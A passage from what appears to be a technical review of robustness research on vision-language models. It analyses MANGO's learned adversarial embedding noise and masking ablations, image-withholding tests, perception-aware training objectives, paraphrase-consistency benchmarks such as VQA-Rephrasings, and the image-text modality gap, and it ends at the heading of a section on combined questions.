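Per-example noise uses a different direction for each point. It adds −w/5, or (−0.6, −0.8), to the "yes" example, lowering its score to −3. It adds +w/5 to the "no" example, raising its score to 3, so both answers are now wrong.

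Noise in a random direction, at an angle a to w, changes the score by 5 cos a. The "yes" example fails only if this change is below −2, which happens when a is more than 113.6 degrees. This is true of about 37% of directions. By symmetry, the "no" example also fails about 37% of the time.

A generator that outputs either +w/5 or −w/5 produces noise along the most harmful line through the plane, but its choice of sign doesn't depend on which example receives the noise. Either sign therefore makes only one of the two answers wrong. Adding +w/5 flips the "no" example's answer but raises the "yes" example's score from 2 to 7. Adding −w/5 flips the "yes" example's answer and makes the "no" example's answer harder to flip.

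The table adds the average logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin after adding the noise.

| Noise of norm 1 | Wrong answers | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.13 |
| Random direction | 37% | 0.84 |
| Generator choosing +w/5 or −w/5 | 50% | 1.52 |
| Per-example | 100% | 3.05 |

Suppose the generator always outputs +w/5. The error rate is still 50% and the average loss is still 1.52, but the "no" class becomes harder to classify and the "yes" class becomes easier. This noise is poor for training because a deep network could learn to recognise the one fixed vector and subtract it, without becoming more robust to other changes.

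The training objective does not prevent this. For a fixed model, a generator's expected loss is an average over the vectors it produces, so always producing the single most damaging vector is at least as good as producing a mixture. Any variety has to come from the random input, the limits of the generator's architecture, and the succession of new generators. This may be why Rusak and colleagues found saved generators so useful. They also tested an AlexNet network that its developers had trained against perturbations shared by all images. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C was 22.2%, compared with 21.1% after standard training, but its accuracy on the corruptions other than noise was slightly lower, at 23.1% compared with 23.9%.

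The two-dimensional example overstates the effect of random noise. With the same margins in 2,048 dimensions, the size of a region feature, per-example noise would still cause 100% errors and the generator 50%. But noise of norm 1 in a random direction would typically change the score by only about 0.11, because √2,048 is about 45, so it would almost never overcome a margin of 2. According to the rule of Fawzi and colleagues, random noise would have to be about 45 times as long as the smallest harmful noise to cause an error.

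The example makes the generator's task easier in one respect. Because the classifier is linear and has only two answers, the most harmful directions for the two points lie along the same line. In a model with 3,129 answers, the most harmful direction for a question about colour may have little effect on a question about counting, so a shared distribution has to be a compromise between many directions.

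### Which parts of the generator matter

Li and colleagues removed parts of MANGO one at a time and measured the effect on two benchmarks. VQA-Rephrasings contains reworded questions, and VQA-LOL contains logical combinations of simple questions.

| Version of MANGO | VQA-Rephrasings | VQA-LOL |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 65.80% | 56.61% |
| Without the KL terms | 65.01% | 54.55% |
| Without replacing the generator | 65.48% | 54.57% |
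| With a one-layer linear generator | 65.54% | 53.14% |

UNITER without noise scores 64.56% on VQA-Rephrasings, so removing the KL terms eliminates almost two thirds of MANGO's gain there. Each of the other two changes lowers the score by about 0.3 points or less. On VQA-LOL, every change lowers the score by at least two points.

Small differences in the ablation may be due to chance. In the main experiments, the full method scored 56.22% and 56.49% on the two parts of VQA-LOL. No average of these can reach the 56.61% reported in the ablation, so that score must come from a different run or calculation. The differences on VQA-Rephrasings for the last two versions are about as small as this discrepancy. The larger losses on VQA-LOL are better evidence that replacing the generator and giving it several layers both matter.

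The ablation with the linear generator compares a learned nonlinear distribution with a learned Gaussian one, not learned noise with ordinary Gaussian noise. A linear layer that receives Gaussian numbers can only produce Gaussian numbers, with a different mean and different amounts of variation in each direction, but training still selects the directions that raise the loss. (Rescaling the outputs to norm 1 then puts them on a sphere.) In the constructed example, a single linear layer would be enough for the best possible generator. It would multiply w by a random number, and rescaling the result to norm 1 would give +w/5 or −w/5 with equal probability.

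For images, the same simplification removes the advantage of learning. Rusak and colleagues tried a one-layer generator with 12 parameters, which can only shift and mix the three colour values of each pixel's noise. It scored 49.5% on ImageNet-C, compared with 49.4% for ordinary Gaussian noise and 50.7% to 51.1% for generators with two to five layers. On the corruptions other than noise, the one-layer generator scored 46.6%, half a point below Gaussian noise, and the deeper ones scored 47.0% to 47.7%.

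### Gaussian against learned noise

The most direct test of whether MANGO's noise needs to be adversarial compares it with Gaussian noise, without masking any regions or words. Li and colleagues ran this comparison on five benchmarks, adding noise to either the image or the text. VQA-LOL Compose combines existing questions, while VQA-LOL Supplement uses new ones that a program wrote from fixed rules. The IV-VQA column gives the percentage of flips, which are cases where erasing an irrelevant object from the photograph changes the answer, so lower is better.

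| Noise | VQA-Rephrasings | LOL Compose | LOL Supplement | IV-VQA flips | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.56 | 54.54 | 50.00 | 8.47 | 47.29 |
| Gaussian, image | 65.17 | 54.46 | 50.68 | 8.45 | 47.29 |
| Learned, image | 65.42 | 54.59 | 52.54 | 7.52 | 47.38 |
| Gaussian, text | 64.73 | 53.66 | 54.59 | 8.46 | 46.59 |
| Learned, text | 65.36 | 54.12 | 52.95 | 7.99 | 47.09 |

Learned noise does better than Gaussian noise in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception is text noise on VQA-LOL Supplement, where Gaussian noise scores 54.59% and learned noise 52.95%, although Li and colleagues describe the improvement as universal. Several of the nine gains are tiny. For image noise, they are 0.09 points on VQA-CP v2 and 0.13 on LOL Compose. The clearest advantages of learned image noise are a gain of 1.86 points on LOL Supplement and a reduction in flips from 8.45% to 7.52%. With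 learned noise on the text alone, the model does slightly worse on LOL Compose and VQA-CP v2 than with no noise.

The Gaussian noise was also much larger than the learned noise. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in d dimensions has a length of about σ√d. Li and colleagues used σ = 0.5, which gives a length of about 23 for a region feature with 2,048 dimensions and about 14 for a word embedding with 768. The learned noise had a length of 1. If that limit applied to all the regions or words of an example together, rather than to each vector, the difference was even larger.

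Li and colleagues use σ = 0.5 and add noise to half of each batch, which matches the best setting of Rusak and colleagues for pixels. There is no reason to expect the same σ to suit embeddings, and Li and colleagues report no other value. Matching the learned noise would have required a σ of about 0.022 for regions and 0.036 for words. In NEFTune, Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing their noise by the square root of the product of the embedding dimension and the number of word pieces, which keeps the noise's total length about the same for any model and any length of text.

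Noise that is 23 times as long can cause many more errors, but it can also destroy what the model should learn from. In the constructed example, extended to 2,048 dimensions, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 would cause errors about 21% of the time, while random noise of norm 1 would cause almost none. If UNITER's word embeddings are still about as long as BERT's, roughly 1, noise of length 14 would overwhelm them and make half of the training questions almost unreadable.

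That could explain the one table cell where Gaussian noise does better. Adding heavy noise to words is similar to hiding them, and when Li and colleagues combined learned text noise with inserted mask tokens, accuracy on LOL Supplement rose from 52.95% to 56.54%. The untreated model scores 50.00% on this yes/no test, so almost any change that made it less dependent on familiar questions could have helped it a lot. No experiment tests this explanation.

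In the FANoise experiments on current vision-language models, Li and colleagues, a different group from MANGO's, also found that scores rose with the strength of the noise and then fell. They settled on a noise length of about 0.1. When they added Gaussian noise to embeddings with 1,536 dimensions, a length of 0.3 left only about the 600 strongest directions of variation distinguishable from noise, and a length of 1 left about 180. Testing Gaussian noise at a single untuned value of σ therefore can't show how well it performs at its best.

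The KL terms also confound the comparison. Learned noise comes with a penalty on any difference between noisy and clean answers, but the Gaussian baseline has only the ordinary loss. The ablation on VQA-Rephrasings suggests how much this matters. MANGO without the KL terms scored 65.01%, even with masking and with learned noise on both inputs, while Gaussian noise on the image alone scored 65.17%. The VQA-CP v2 results also suggest that the KL terms matter. Learned noise was ahead by just 0.09 points on the image side and 0.50 on the text side, and neither noise had KL terms on that test if the comparison used the same settings as the main experiments.

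Results from language models suggest that much of MANGO's gain could come from its KL terms, which penalise changed answers. R3F, the method of Aghajanyan and colleagues, used random noise with the same KL penalty and roughly matched adversarial methods. Li and colleagues didn't test MANGO with Gaussian noise of norm 1 in place of the learned noise, keeping the KL terms and masking, so their results can't separate the benefit of learning the noise from that of the KL terms.

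The results also don't show that learned noise by itself is better than per-example noise. Without masking, learned image noise scored 65.42% on VQA-Rephrasings, and VILLA scored 65.35%. VILLA was ahead on LOL Compose (54.90% against 54.59%) and LOL Supplement (56.17% against 52.54%), and it had fewer flips on IV-VQA (7.07% against 7.52%). Learned noise was ahead on VQA-CP v2 (47.38% against 46.39%). VILLA used adversarial noise in both pre-training and fine-tuning, which probably explains part of its lead. When MANGO started from VILLA's pre-trained weights, it outperformed VILLA on seven of nine robustness benchmarks, but that version also used masking.

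## What do masked image regions and inserted mask tokens add?

MANGO's noise changes the numbers inside each word or image-region vector but not how many vectors there are. Li and colleagues therefore also set some region features to zero at random and insert mask tokens into the question during training. After training, the model receives complete images and questions.

MANGO inserts mask tokens into the question without removing any words, unlike masked-word pre-training. If it adds two mask tokens to "What animal is next to the cat?", all seven words remain and the correct answer is still "dog". The model only has to learn to ignore the mask tokens.

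Masking image regions removes information from the input. At a masking rate of 0.15, the program zeroes the dog's region about 15% of the time, while the target answer remains "dog". The model may still get some of the dog's features from an overlapping box, such as the sofa's. If it can't, training rewards it for guessing from the rest of the scene.

Li and colleagues introduced masking because training and test sets differ in question length and in the image regions detected. VQA-LOL's combined questions are much longer than the training questions. In IV-VQA and its counting counterpart CV-VQA, software has erased objects from the photographs, so the detector finds a different set of regions. Zeroing a region imitates this only roughly, because the detector computes ordinary, nonzero features for the background that fills the gap.

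### How much of the length gap can masking close?

VQA v2 training questions average 6.2 words. Test questions average 12.1 words in VQA-LOL Compose and 15.2 in VQA-LOL Supplement, which is 5.9 and 9.0 words longer. Li and colleagues don't specify whether the text masking rate applies to each word or to each question, and this makes a large difference. The table shows both readings for a rate of 0.45.

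| What the rate of 0.45 applies to | Average length | Gap closed, Compose | Gap closed, Supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word | 9.0 | 47% | 31% |
| Each question, one token at most | 6.7 | 8% | 5% |

Even on the first reading, a six-word question reaches 12 tokens only if the program inserts a mask token at all six opportunities, which happens less than 1% of the time. The inserted tokens also have no content, so they can accustom the model to longer sequences but can't teach it to combine two clauses joined by "and" or to apply a "not".

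### What the ablations found

Li and colleagues trained UNITER-base with learned noise on one input, with and without masking that input. In the last row, both inputs have noise and masking.

| Training | VQA-Rephrasings | LOL Compose | LOL Supplement | IV-VQA flips | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image noise | 65.42 | 54.59 | 52.54 | 7.52 | 47.38 |
| Image noise and masking | 65.51 | 56.67 | 55.20 | 7.39 | 47.51 |
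| Text noise | 65.36 | 54.12 | 52.95 | 7.99 | 47.09 |
| Text noise and masking | 65.63 | 55.79 | 56.54 | 7.53 | 47.45 |
| Both | 65.80 | 56.22 | 56.49 | 7.32 | 47.52 |

Masking matters mainly on VQA-LOL. On VQA-LOL Compose, learned noise alone gives almost no improvement, so nearly the whole gain depends on masking. On VQA-LOL Supplement, masking accounts for slightly more than half of the gain. On VQA-Rephrasings, most of the gain comes from the noise, and masking adds less than 0.3 points. The effect of masking on VQA-CP v2 is under 0.4 points, which could be chance, because plain UNITER-base has two scores on that benchmark in the same paper that differ by 0.36 points (46.93% and 47.29%).

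Two of Li and colleagues' results suggest that question length isn't the main cause of the VQA-LOL gains, although they explain the gains partly by length. Image masking leaves the question's length unchanged but raises Compose by 2.08 points, more than the 1.67 points from text masking. Text masking also reduces flips on IV-VQA, where the questions average 5.85 words, shorter than the training questions. Perhaps masking works more like dropout, making the model less dependent on any single region or familiar sequence of words. That would also explain why masking both inputs is no better on VQA-LOL than masking one. If the two kinds of masking corrected separate mismatches, their gains should add up.

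No run in the ablation uses masking without noise, so it remains possible that masking alone would produce the whole gain on Compose.

Li and colleagues tested masking with VILLA's per-example noise. Starting from the same adversarially pre-trained model, VILLA with masking scored 55.96% on VQA-LOL and 65.46% on VQA-Rephrasings, while MANGO scored 56.55% and 65.91%. MANGO's lead over VILLA therefore doesn't come from masking alone. Masking does seem to explain part of it, since VILLA's two VQA-LOL scores without masking average 55.54%. The remaining leads of 0.59 and 0.45 points are small and could depend on whether masking rates that suit MANGO also suit VILLA.

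### Masking rates and the claim of a task-agnostic method

Li and colleagues call MANGO task-agnostic, which is accurate for its data and objective. MANGO needs no extra questions or annotations, and the same method added 0.4 to 1.0 points on four tasks other than VQA. The description is less accurate for the settings, because the masking rates varied by benchmark, from 0 to 0.15 for images and from 0.15 to 0.6 for text, and Li and colleagues found that training was sensitive to both rates.

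Five of the nine robustness benchmarks use the same VQA v2 training questions, but where their masking rates differ, the reported scores come from different models, each trained for one kind of test. A deployed model has a single set of weights, and its developers don't know whether the next question will be a rewording or a logical combination. A comparison of training and test questions also motivated the masking, and developers can't make that comparison for questions users haven't asked yet.

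Most of the scores come from validation questions. If Li and colleagues chose the rates by comparing scores on those questions, the results are somewhat inflated. A fairer test would use the same pair of rates on all five benchmarks and measure how much of the gain remains.

### Masking at test time

Hiding part of the input from a trained model shows whether the model uses that part. If a model still answers "dog" without the photograph, the question alone was enough to produce that answer.

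*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) removed the images from six benchmarks and left the questions unchanged. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. This ratio overstates how much the text reveals, because it includes lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, which has college-level questions with four options each, GPT-5.1 answered 47.9% correctly without images and 76.0% with them, a ratio of 63%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores lowers the ratio to 45%, which is still high for a test of vision.

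Their other experiment doesn't have this problem. They fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it outperformed every frontier multimodal model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions must therefore contain patterns that give away many of the answers.

Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 75% of MMMU-Pro. But if three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions, so the filter probably discards many sound questions. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) avoids this problem by pairing images for which the same question has opposite answers. A model that gives the same answer to both without seeing the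 images gets one of each pair right and scores exactly 50%.

The way the image is withheld also affects the result. GPT-5.1 did worse in most categories when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess, so tests that prompt models this way may underestimate how well they can do from the text alone. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) used a plain grey image for one model because that model returned nothing without an image.

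Removing the whole image can't show which part of it a model relies on. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) hid parts of the image. They tested seven open models on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. The models scored 94% to 98% with the photograph and 50% to 57% without it, so they do use the image. But they still scored 76% to 81% with three quarters of the image area blacked out.

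The next experiment used only photographs that contain the object in question. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "yes" for 99% of the originals and for 94% after Lan and colleagues blacked out the object's pixels. The model may have recognized the object from its black silhouette, and blacking out the whole box around it lowered the rate to 84%. When they replaced the object with an unrelated one, making "no" the correct answer, Qwen3-VL-8B still answered "yes" 34% of the time. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" 63% of the time, so these models often infer an object from its surroundings.

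MANGO's image masking could encourage the same habit, because it keeps "dog" as the target even when the dog's region is zeroed out. But on CV-VQA, where erasing an object should lower the count by one, MANGO made fewer consistency errors than UNITER, so that test shows no sign of harm.

Masking can also be used to find the part of an image that misleads a model. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) gives the example of a pink raven, where hiding the image tokens that evoke the model's learned expectations moved its answer towards "pink". Across five tasks and two models, hiding these tokens worked better than hiding the same number of random ones.

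### Training a model to change its answer

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, turned test-time masking into a training objective. They started from GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several solutions to each problem and training favours those that score above the group's average. To GRPO's objective they added a KL term:

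J = J_GRPO + γ · KL( π(o | q, I) ‖ π(o | q, I_mask) )

Here π gives the model's probabilities for a written solution o, q is the question, I is the image, and I_mask is the same image with, for example, 60% of its patches hidden. Training raises J, so it rewards the model if hiding the patches makes its solution less probable. MANGO uses KL divergence in the opposite way, penalising the model if altering the input changes its answers. The two aims are compatible because losing 15% of the regions should seldom change an answer, while losing 60% of the image often should.

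Wang and colleagues hid image patches instead of adding Gaussian noise to the pixels, because even strong noise left the content recognisable. Hiding 60% to 80% of the patches worked best, and choosing them at random worked better than choosing the most salient ones.

The 7-billion-parameter model's average score over nine tests rose from 58.8% to 61.7%. About three fifths of this gain came from one counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. The 3-billion-parameter model's average rose from 47.9% to 49.9%.

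The KL term has no upper limit, which can make training unstable. Suppose the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 with the full image. If hiding the patches lowers this to 0.5, leaving the model unsure between two answers, the KL divergence is 0.37. If the probability falls to 0.01, so that the model is almost certain of the other answer, the divergence is 3.82. The term therefore rewards a confident wrong answer to the masked image about ten times as much as uncertainty. With γ at 0.04, twice the best value, the smaller model's average score collapsed to 34.4%. A collapsed 7-billion-parameter model wrote unrelated words in the middle of its reasoning. Models collapsed sooner when the entire image was hidden. Wang and colleagues prevented collapse at moderate values of γ by also penalising high entropy (how spread out the model's probabilities are), both with and without the mask.

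Later methods try to make the reward more precise. *PRPO* (2026) notes that a large KL divergence may only mean that the model is brittle, so the method also measures the change under slight pixel noise, which should be small. *CPPO* (2026) applies its image-dependent loss only to the words whose entropy rises most when the image loses information. It raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average score on a set of reasoning benchmarks from about 38% to 40%. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) argues against using entropy to choose the words, because a model may be confident of one answer without the image and equally confident of another with it. The entropy then hardly changes, but the KL divergence is large. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) masks the regions that annotators marked as relevant and gives its extra reward only if the final answer is correct.

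The KL term rewards a model for changing its answer when the image is hidden, but it doesn't specify what the new answer should be. If hiding the photograph changes "dog" to "horse", the term rewards the change, even though "horse" is as unfounded as "dog" would have been without the photograph. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) first train the model to match questions with their correct images. They then show it each training question with the correct image, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind and a wrong one of a different kind, and train it to decline in the last three cases.

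Across 15 training runs on ten base models, the rate of unfounded answers to blank or wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray. In a separate diagnostic run, Ahmed and colleagues rewarded the model only for assigning the answer a higher probability with the correct image than with wrong ones. The rate of unfounded answers stayed near its original level, which supports the view that a model needs explicit examples of declining. The main drawback is that the trained models also decline some questions whose image is valid. For one base model, this happened 3.5% to 25% of the time, depending only on the random seed.

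## Do the models give the same answer when a question is reworded?

A model should give the same answer to "Is it safe to turn left?" and "Would it be safe to turn left?" Pythia, a model whose ensemble won the 2018 VQA challenge, answered "yes" to two of four phrasings of this question and "no" to the other two. Asked in four ways what a basket contained, it answered banana, remote, paper and pizza. Both examples come from VQA-Rephrasings, a benchmark that Shah, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2019).

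### How VQA-Rephrasings measures consistency

Shah and colleagues picked one question at random for each of the 40,504 images in the VQA v2 validation set. Annotators saw the question with its correct answer and wrote three rewordings that should have the same answer. A second round of checks flagged 1,320 of the 121,512 rewordings as ungrammatical or different in meaning, and annotators rewrote those.

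Some of the remaining rewordings slightly change the question, so even a perfect model might not reach 100%. For example, "Does this harbor cater to luxury yachts or fishing boats?" became "What type of boats are mainly in the harbour?", to which "sailboats" could be a sensible reply.

The benchmark's main measure is the consensus score, CS(k). It is the share of all subsets of k phrasings in which the model gets every phrasing right. If a model answers m of a group's n phrasings correctly, then

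CS(k) = C(m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose a model answers "dog" to three phrasings of "What animal is next to the cat?" and "sofa" to the fourth. Three of the four single answers are right, so CS(1) = 0.75. Three of the six pairs avoid the wrong answer, so CS(2) = 0.5. One of the four triples does, so CS(3) = 0.25, and CS(4) = 0. The benchmark averages these scores over all groups.

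An answer counts as right here if even one of the ten annotators gave it. The score also measures repeated correctness, which isn't quite the same as consistency. A model that wrongly answers "sofa" four times gets zero, while one that alternates between "dog" and "puppy" may get full marks if annotators gave both answers.

### Cycle consistency

Shah and colleagues also proposed a training method that needs no extra annotations. The model first answers a question Q about an image, giving A′. A second network takes the image and the model's probabilities over answers, and writes a new question Q′ that should have the same meaning as Q. The model then answers Q′, giving A″. With A for the correct answer, the loss is

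L = L_answer(A, A′) + λ_G · L_question(Q, Q′) + λ_C · L_answer(A, A″)

The second term trains the question writer to reproduce the original question, and the third trains the model to answer the new question correctly. The weights are λ_G = 1 and λ_C = 0.5.

The question generator can produce bad questions. When Shah and colleagues trained Pythia on all the generated questions, its score on the standard VQA test fell from 68.58% to 63.77%. When they kept only questions that the model could already answer, or whose encoding was very similar to the original's, the score rose to 68.88%. They also added the third term only after 5,500 training steps, once both networks worked reasonably well.

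Their best model was BAN, a task-specific network that matches question words to image regions. Cycle consistency raised its accuracy on reworded questions only slightly, from 55.87% to 56.59%. Accuracy on the original questions rose by a similar amount, from 64.97% to 65.87%, so the gap stayed at about nine points. However, CS(4) rose from 39.87% to 48.18%.

That last gain, 8.3 points, is probably too large. In any group of four, CS(2) − 2·CS(3) + CS(4) equals 1/6 if exactly two answers are right and zero otherwise, so its average can't be negative. But the published scores for BAN without cycle consistency give −1.95 points. If its CS(2) and CS(3) are correct, its CS(4) must be at least 41.82%, which makes the gain at most 6.4 points.

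### Results for the pre-trained models

Li and colleagues tested UNITER, VILLA and MANGO on the same benchmark. The CS(1) to CS(4) scores in the table together determine how many groups have zero, one, two, three or four right answers, so they also distinguish the questions a model always gets wrong from those where the wording matters.

| Model | Accuracy | All four right, CS(4) | Some right | None right |
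|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAN with cycle consistency | 56.59% | 48.18% | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| UNITER-base | 64.56% | 56.31% | 26.8% | 16.9% |
| VILLA-base | 65.35% | 57.93% | 25.1% | 16.9% |
| MANGO-base | 65.80% | 58.95% | 24.2% | 16.8% |
| UNITER-large | 67.64% | 60.86% | 23.9% | 15.3% |
| MANGO-large | 68.33% | 62.58% | 21.9% | 15.5% |

Even MANGO-large, the best model here, gets at least one phrasing wrong in more than a third of the groups. In 15.5% of groups it gets every phrasing wrong, which suggests that the question or image is too hard for it. In another 21.9%, it gets some phrasings right and others wrong.

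On balance, embedding noise makes the models slightly more reliable on questions they could already answer in some wordings, but doesn't help with questions they got wrong in every wording. From UNITER-base to MANGO-base, the share of groups with mixed results falls by 2.5 points, while the share with no right answer hardly changes. The large models show the same pattern. These results fit the earlier finding that most of MANGO's accuracy gain on this benchmark depends on its penalty for changed answers.

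MANGO-large's accuracy lead over BAN may be smaller than the table shows. BAN's 56.59% covers only the reworded questions, but the 162,000 questions that Li and colleagues list for the benchmark include the originals. If their accuracies cover all 162,000, the comparable figure for BAN is 58.9%, and MANGO-large's lead falls from 11.7 points to 9.4. The consensus scores don't have this problem because they always use all four phrasings.

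### Does varied text in pre-training explain the advantage?

Li and colleagues attribute UNITER's advantage to the many variations of text it saw in pre-training. But roughly half of the advantage is also present on questions that haven't been reworded. On the whole original VQA v2 validation set, UNITER-base scores 70.34% and BAN with cycle consistency 66.77%, a lead of 3.6 points. On VQA-Rephrasings, the lead is 8.0 points, or 5.7 if the original questions are included. Varied text could explain the larger lead on reworded questions, but so could other differences between the models, such as UNITER's transformer architecture.

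LXMERT's score on VQA-Rephrasings fits the explanation but is weak evidence about robustness to wording. LXMERT was pre-trained on VQA questions as well as captions, and it scores 67.20%, 2.6 points above UNITER-base, despite scoring slightly lower on the standard VQA test (72.31% against 72.70%). But VQA-Rephrasings draws on the VQA validation set, part of which was in LXMERT's pre-training data, so the model may have learned the answers to some of the original questions. MANGO raised LXMERT's score to 68.61%, a gain of 1.4 points, and that comparison is fairer because both versions had the same pre-training.

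A direct test would be to pre-train the same network twice on the same images, once with varied captions and once with uniform ones. The MANGO experiments don't include this test.

### How a steady total can hide changed answers

Newer models can seem almost immune to rewording if one looks only at their total scores. *OpenView* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can infer what lies outside the frame of a photograph. Its benchmark has 1,155 multiple-choice questions, and a model gets credit only if both its choice and its explanation are correct. When a language model reworded every question, GPT-5's score fell from 59.74% to 59.57%, a difference of two questions.

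Scores on the benchmark's two types of question moved in opposite directions. GPT-5 went from 377 correct to 370 on questions about what the surroundings probably contain, and from 313 to 318 on questions about what would appear if the camera turned. At least 12 questions must therefore have changed between right and wrong. The number could be as high as 932, because gains and losses within each type cancel out in these totals. GPT-4o's score fell by 28 on the second type and rose by 10 on the first, a net loss of 18, so at least 38 questions must have changed.

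In the pathology experiments of *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), rewording changed 8% to 23% of the answers but had no detectable effect on the accuracy of any of the four systems. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and rewording changes 20 of the answers. If eight go from right to wrong, eight from wrong to right, and four from one wrong answer to another, accuracy stays the same. This hardly matters for a benchmark ranking, but a doctor who gets a different diagnosis after rephrasing a question has good reason to distrust both diagnoses.

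Other papers also find that rewording a question often changes the result. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a model for chest X-rays reversed 14.6% of its yes/no answers when questions were reworded. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), the outcome was the same for all eight phrasings of a simple colour question in 81.7% of cases on average. *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-VL-3B contradicted itself. The model correctly answered "no" when asked whether a scene had more people on the sidewalk than cars on the road, but chose "greater" when asked whether the number of people was greater or less than the number of cars.

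These rates aren't directly comparable with the consensus scores from 2020 because the tasks and the number of phrasings differ. Many recent tests, including OpenView and *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025), use a language model to reword the questions, and it may sometimes change their meaning. A count of changed answers also needs a baseline, because a model that chooses its words partly at random can give different answers to the same question.

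### Making a model agree with itself

The benchmark *MM-R³* (2024) scores consistency separately from accuracy. Its rewording task has 3,516 test items, taken from questions about infographics and questions that require outside knowledge. Two free-text answers count as consistent if they score above 0.7 for similarity in meaning, whether or not they are correct.

*Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models* (Chou, Chandhok and colleagues, 2025) used this benchmark to test a method that adjusts a model while it is in use. For each question, the model answers several rewordings. The method groups similar answers and takes the most frequent answer in the largest group as a provisional target. It then updates the model's weights, usually for one to four steps, to make that answer more likely for every rewording. A second loss makes the probability distributions for the different rewordings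 more similar. The method does not use the correct answer.

| Model | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 48.55% | 79.11% | 36.18% | 39.58% |
| LLaVA-Next | 49.18% | 85.18% | 42.89% | 44.74% |
| Qwen2-VL | 65.78% | 93.60% | 66.72% | 72.14% |

Consistency rises by 28 to 36 points, but accuracy by only 2 to 5. This is expected, because the method trains a model to repeat its own majority answer, which corrects the exceptions when the majority is right but makes every answer wrong when it is not. In an ablation on LLaVA-Next, the majority target accounted for nearly all of the improvement in consistency. Consistency was 52.3% without the method, 52.9% with only the loss on the distributions, and 85.6% with only the majority target.

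Fine-tuning on labelled data gave LLaVA-1.5 higher accuracy than the test-time method (42.55% against 39.58%) but lower consistency (63.79% against 79.11%). The test-time method also needs several extra passes for every question and access to the model's weights, so it can't be used with closed models. A majority vote over rewordings would be simpler and would work with any model, but it would also need multiple passes per question.

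A model can be consistent without being correct. In the chest X-ray study, a model trained only for consistency learned to give the same answer to every question, so the researchers had to add a loss for correct answers. MANGO's objective already contains such a loss. *PSF-Med* (2026) reports that systems that receive only the text of a medical question can give consistent answers because they rely on what is usually true, and that models that attend more to the diseased region are sometimes more sensitive to wording. A low rate of changed answers therefore doesn't prove that a model used the image.

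### The gap between image and text embeddings

One possible cause of this sensitivity is the modality gap. CLIP and similar models encode images and texts separately, then choose the text whose vector is nearest to the image's. The image vectors occupy one region of the embedding space and the text vectors another, and the modality gap is the vector between their averages. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) argue that this gap makes the models' choices less robust. In one of their examples, CLIP correctly labels an image as a dog when the candidate captions begin "a photo of a", but labels it as a frog when they begin "photograph of the".

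Their argument is geometric. With the origin midway between two candidate texts, x₁ and x₂, and the image vector at y, the model chooses x₁ if (x₁ − x₂)·y is positive. Independent noise with standard deviation σ in each dimension of the two text vectors changes this quantity by a random amount with standard deviation √2·σ·‖y‖, so the noise matters more when the image is further from the texts. Removing the gap shortens y but barely changes (x₁ − x₂)·y, because the gap is roughly perpendicular to the differences between texts.

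For example, suppose the gap has length 1.2 and the rest of y has length 0.5. Then ‖y‖ is 1.3 with the gap and 0.5 without it, so closing the gap reduces the effect of the noise by a factor of 2.6. Noise that changed the model's choice 16% of the time would then change it about 0.5% of the time. In experiments with Gaussian noise, shifting the text vectors to close the gap made the choices of several CLIP-type models more stable, with no loss of accuracy and no retraining.

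The evidence on rewording is weaker. Chowers and colleagues changed the answer choices rather than the questions, replacing the correct answer with another acceptable one and the wrong answers with other wrong ones. Closing the gap raised accuracy on these altered choices, but accuracy doesn't measure how often a model changes its answer. Their proof doesn't cover rewording either, because it assumes noise that averages to zero, and a change of wording tends to shift many text vectors in a common direction. In related work, *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) tested 15 multimodal language models. None answered consistently when the same content appeared as text, as an image or as a mixture, and consistency was correlated with the similarity between a model's image and text embeddings. The correlation doesn't establish that closing the gap would make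 such a model consistent.

Chowers and colleagues compared more than 400 caption templates and found that changing the template shifts the dimensions of CLIP's text vectors in a strongly correlated way. Adding independent Gaussian noise to embeddings during training therefore imitates rewording poorly. MANGO's generator can produce correlated noise because its layers mix the dimensions, but it is trained to produce noise that misleads the model, whether or not any rewording would have a similar effect.

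## Can the models handle combined questions and the steps behind an answer?

Rewording a question doesn't change the correct answer, but inserting "not" reverses it, and joining two questions with "and" or "or" makes the answer depend on the answers to both. Li and colleagues tested UNITER, VILLA and MANGO on two sets of such combined questions. They also used two benchmarks, VQA-Introspect and GQA, whose questions depend on several simpler observations.

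### Combining questions with "and", "or" and "not"

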